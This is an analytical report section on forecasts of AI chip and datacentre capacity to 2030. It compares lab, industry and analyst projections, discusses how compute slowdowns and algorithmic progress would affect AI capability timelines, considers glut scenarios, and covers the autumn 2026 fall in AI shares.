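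The leading laboratories plan to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast that its datacentre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Building ten more gigawatts would cost about $300 billion, so the plan depends heavily on partners who will pay for construction and collect rent from OpenAI later.

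Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* updates the AI Futures Project's forecast, which had the world's AI computing reaching 435 gigawatts by 2030. The update assumes that shortages, mainly of EUV machines, will slow annual growth from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If the growth rate falls in equal steps and computing starts from the earlier estimate of 44 gigawatts in late 2026, the total in 2030 is about 380 gigawatts, with about 115 added that year. That addition is well below the 150 to 300 gigawatts a year that EUV machines could plausibly support.

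Nvidia's Jensen Huang forecasts $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2030. His forecast is for spending rather than hardware, and his company sells most of the equipment in question. Spending would reach that range if it grew about 40% a year from $600 billion in 2025. That would put it at $840 billion in 2026, not far above FactSet's estimate of nearly $800 billion for the largest buyers. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Huang's total would pay for 100 to 133 gigawatts in 2030, close to the figure derived from Europe 2031. If shortages of memory and turbines raised the cost to $40 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for only 75 to 100.

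S&P Global (2026) builds its forecast from what customers will use the hardware for. It projects that revenue from inference infrastructure will grow from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, overtaking training in 2027. Over the same period, it projects growth from $127 billion to $336 billion for training and from $109 billion to $295 billion for data preparation. The total for 2030 is about $1.2 trillion, less than half of Huang's lower figure. Differences in definition probably explain some of that gap, since S&P Global's total for 2025 was also lower, at $337 billion against the $600 billion in Huang's comparison.

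| Forecast | Chip assumption | Result | What moves it most | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer | Run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Power | Buyers |
| AI 2027 | Stock grows 2.25-fold a year | 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 | Annual growth rate | Buyers |
| Europe 2031 | Growth slows to 1.25-fold by 2031 | About 380 gigawatts in 2030 | EUV machines | Buyers |
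| OpenAI's plan | Partners deliver about 12 gigawatts | Sixfold growth from 2025 to 2027 | Financing | Chips |
| Huang | Supply follows spending | $3 trillion to $4 trillion | Cost per gigawatt | Chips |
| S&P Global | Supply follows use | $1.2 trillion in 2030 | Growth of inference | Chips |

None of these forecasts includes the way prices balance supply and demand. Those that model chip supply assume that someone will buy everything the factories make, and those that model spending assume that the factories will keep up. In practice, a shortage raises rents, which drives away some customers and encourages others to economise, while a glut lowers rents, which attracts customers and gives them less reason to economise.

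### Three growth rates to 2030

The next table projects the annual supply of accelerators from 2026 at three growth rates. Two are TSMC's old and new guidance for AI revenue growth, 45% and about 57% a year, and the third is a doubling every year. The starting point is 25 gigawatts of new chips in 2026 (about 31 million H100-equivalents), which is near the middle of the earlier estimates.

| Annual growth | Chips made in 2030 | Cost at $30 billion per gigawatt | Stock at end of 2030, no better chips | Stock if computing per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year |
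|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 110 GW | $3.3 trillion | 390 million | 1.3 billion |
| 57% | 150 GW | $4.6 trillion | 480 million | 1.7 billion |
| 100% | 400 GW | $12 trillion | 980 million | 3.8 billion |

The last two columns count H100-equivalents and assume that nobody retires a chip. Raising annual growth from 45% to 57%, a difference that mattered to TSMC's investors, increases the stock by only about a quarter. Doubling every year makes the stock 2.5 times as large as 45% growth does. Better chip design has a larger effect than either change, more than tripling the total in the 45% row.

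Doubling every year until 2030 is very hard to believe. It would take twice as many EUV machines as Patel expects, unless the machines run much faster. It would also cost three or four times as much as Huang forecasts. The 45% row fits both forecasts.

Even the growth in that row would be enough for slow token growth, provided software and smaller models made up a factor of 3. The stock would grow 26-fold in four years, while tokens would grow 81-fold at threefold a year. At sevenfold a year, tokens would grow about 2,400-fold, and software and smaller models would have to make up a factor of about 90.

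### Whether fewer chips would delay advanced AI

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that the world's cumulative computing will exceed 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. They say this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely. But the limit is very loose, at about 4,000 times the computing that the largest stock in the table above would perform in a year at full speed (about 2.4 × 10³² FLOP).

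Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a more precise argument in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, starting from the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing used for research and development also grew at a steady rate.

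Their model has two parts:

- time horizon depends on training compute × algorithmic efficiency
- growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in compute for experiments

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the two kinds of compute grow together, the parts combine into one equation:

- growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

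The number s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute have both grown steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. In this model, if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

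Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so differences in performance come mostly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and test, and 95% after they corrected for small models having received relatively more training data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, extra compute will lengthen time horizons less in future than it did before 2025. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

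Under OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the formula implies that models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than if compute had continued on its trend. If models must complete tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon has further to grow and more of that growth falls in the slow years.

These dates depend on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. The paper also sketches a version that includes labour, in which the delay depends on how fast AI systems take over researchers' work. The following table shows results for that version. It assumes that algorithms and training compute have contributed equally to progress, which roughly fits the paper's estimates, that research depends on labour and compute in the proportions Tadepalli used (0.55 and 0.45), and that both inputs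 used to grow at the same rate.

| Growth of compute | Growth of research labour | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 7 months |
| Halved | Halved | 14 months |
| Halved | Unchanged | 11 months |
| Halved | Doubled | 8 months |

If AI agents can do enough of the research, a severe slowdown in chip supply barely delays progress. Whether they can is one of the main disagreements about AI timelines. The paper's main model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that hardware growth hardly matters. In a July 2026 follow-up listed in METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask whether such self-improvement could sustain itself.

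### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A sudden increase in TSMC's chip supply can't explain the acceleration, because world computing capacity grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

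Part of this sudden improvement may have come from hardware, although it seems to show algorithms substituting for chips. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its supply of chips kept growing. Around March 2026, OpenAI released a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, solving its problems let OpenAI apply all that research and use chips it already had for larger runs. If so, the improvement can't continue at the same speed once OpenAI has caught up.

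The older data fit that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A long flat stretch makes any later fall look steep. Mowshowitz also says a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison, and OpenAI says its test sample is small. There are only 13 models, so a few points determine the second line.

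METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish report. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break in 2026. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as with the Claude Sonnet models described earlier. In another example, from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and the indices let models write as many as they need. If so, some of the gains that didn't require a better base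 model required more inference, which moved demand for chips from training to serving.

Research into algorithms itself requires chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, who trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year. The estimates may differ because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and some methods improve efficiency only in much larger runs.

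Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what this means if AI research becomes automated while the supply of chips stays fixed. In an invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ with the previous year's methods, so its algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. Davidson considers this bias small and doubts that it would prevent runaway progress.

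The example could also support the opposite conclusion. In the models Davidson describes, progress feeds on itself if r, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, is above 1. Replacing 3.3 with 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. The bias is harmless only if r is well above 1, and companies haven't published the data needed to check.

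The website Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found no clear bottleneck to its research from algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, though METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. Chips could remain important even if algorithms improve rapidly. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices would rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to chip supply, because each chip could then do more valuable work. Chip rental prices did rise in 2026, although more expensive memory and electricity could also account for some of the increase.

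### The risk of too many chips

Forecasts can also be too high. Matsuoka asks whether customers will pay for all the capacity that companies plan to build, and gives five scenarios for 2026 to 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | Token growth stays near twofold a year, and owners of older, paid-off chips set the price |
| Commoditisation crash | 25% | Growth falls below 1.7-fold, or prices for the best models collapse, and recent buyers of chips lose money |
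| Jevons absorption | 20% | Growth stays at 2.5-fold or more, and all the capacity pays for itself |
| System-layer shift | 18% | Models become cheap, and profits go to the software that chooses between them and to a few top models |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls on model weights divide the world market |

The probabilities are Matsuoka's judgement, and the figure for a crash changed from 15% to 30% and then to 25% as the paper was revised. The calculation behind them is more useful. Matsuoka assumes that planned construction will raise capacity 2.6-fold by 2029, or 38% a year, and that the data a chip has to move for each token will fall by 30% a year. To keep the machines equally busy, tokens must grow by 1.38 ÷ 0.7, or about twofold a year. If the data moved per token falls by only 15% a year, the required growth is 1.6-fold, and if it falls by 45%, about 2.4-fold.

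Matsuoka's assumption that capacity will grow by 45% in 2027 is probably too low. If the world's stock is 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 45% growth means adding about 22 million, fewer than the 31 million added in 2026. But TSMC's packaging output is on course to grow by about 65%. If chip deliveries grow as fast, capacity will roughly double in 2027, and tokens will have to grow 2.9-fold to keep it as busy as before. That is close to the bottom of the range in the public token counts, so the margin for error is smaller than Matsuoka's threshold suggests. The comparison is rough, because Matsuoka measures capacity by memory speed and these figures measure it by arithmetic speed.

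Current rents, however, are well above cost. Matsuoka's formula gives a cost of $2.75 an hour for a GB300 chip bought in 2026, of which $2.35 is for hardware, $0.15 for electricity and $0.25 for operations. In late November, the implied rent for a B300 was $10.85 an hour. At that price, a fully rented chip would pay for itself in about eleven months. Rents could fall by two-thirds and still cover the cost.

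Matsuoka also spreads hardware costs over four years, while Google uses six. Using six years would lower the hourly cost to just under $2 and reduce new buyers' disadvantage against owners of paid-off H100s from 3.2-fold to 2.3-fold. That helps only if the chip is still worth running in its fifth and sixth years. The H100's recovery in 2026 is encouraging, but it happened during a shortage.

In this model, the share of tokens that must sell at premium prices for a chip to break even depends heavily on when the chip is bought. Matsuoka thinks 10 to 20% of tokens could plausibly sell at those prices. Chips bought in 2027 need only 8 to 11%. Chips bought in 2028 or 2029 could need up to 38% if memory stays expensive and competition lowers the prices of the best models. If the best models' prices hold, the most exposed buyers are those of 2026, who paid peak prices for memory and need 31%.

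Matsuoka's base case for token demand uses a Goldman Sachs forecast of 24-fold growth between 2026 and 2030, or 2.2-fold a year. In the downside case, growth slows from threefold in 2026 to 1.1-fold in 2030, demand for computing peaks around 2028, and less than 60% of capacity is in use by 2030. Google's API traffic showed no such slowdown in the third quarter of 2026.

Price matters more here than in the other forecasts because it determines who goes bankrupt. But Matsuoka keeps construction fixed to compare the cases, and acknowledges that companies would cancel projects in a slump or add them in a boom. Cheaper tokens would also attract some new customers. Cancelled projects and new customers would both make a glut smaller than the model shows, though a fab already under construction can't be adjusted so easily.

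### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors became much more worried about AI spending in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip companies had fallen by a quarter over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow datacentre construction.

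A fall of that size can happen without any change in demand for tokens. In a standard valuation formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If they require 10% and expect growth of 7%, the share is worth 33 times that profit. If they then require 11%, perhaps because lending looks riskier, it is worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter with profit and expected growth unchanged. Lowering expected growth from 7% to 6% has the same effect, so it's impossible to tell from the share price alone which of the two changed.

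Rents and order books measure current demand more directly than share prices do, and they remained strong. The available rental prices for the B200 rose between September and late November, while chip shares were falling. TSMC had raised its sales forecast in October. Share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, so investors could believe that chips were scarce in 2026 and still expect too many by 2029.

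Falling share prices can also limit the supply of computing by making it harder to raise money. Matsuoka traces how trouble could spread from OpenAI, which has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years while reportedly losing around $14 billion in 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would struggle with the debt it took on to build the datacentres and would order fewer chips from Nvidia. Memory makers would then be opening new factories in 2027 and 2028 as demand fell. Some of the largest sums are also less firm than they sound. Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI, for example, was only a letter of intent, and it stalled in early 2026.
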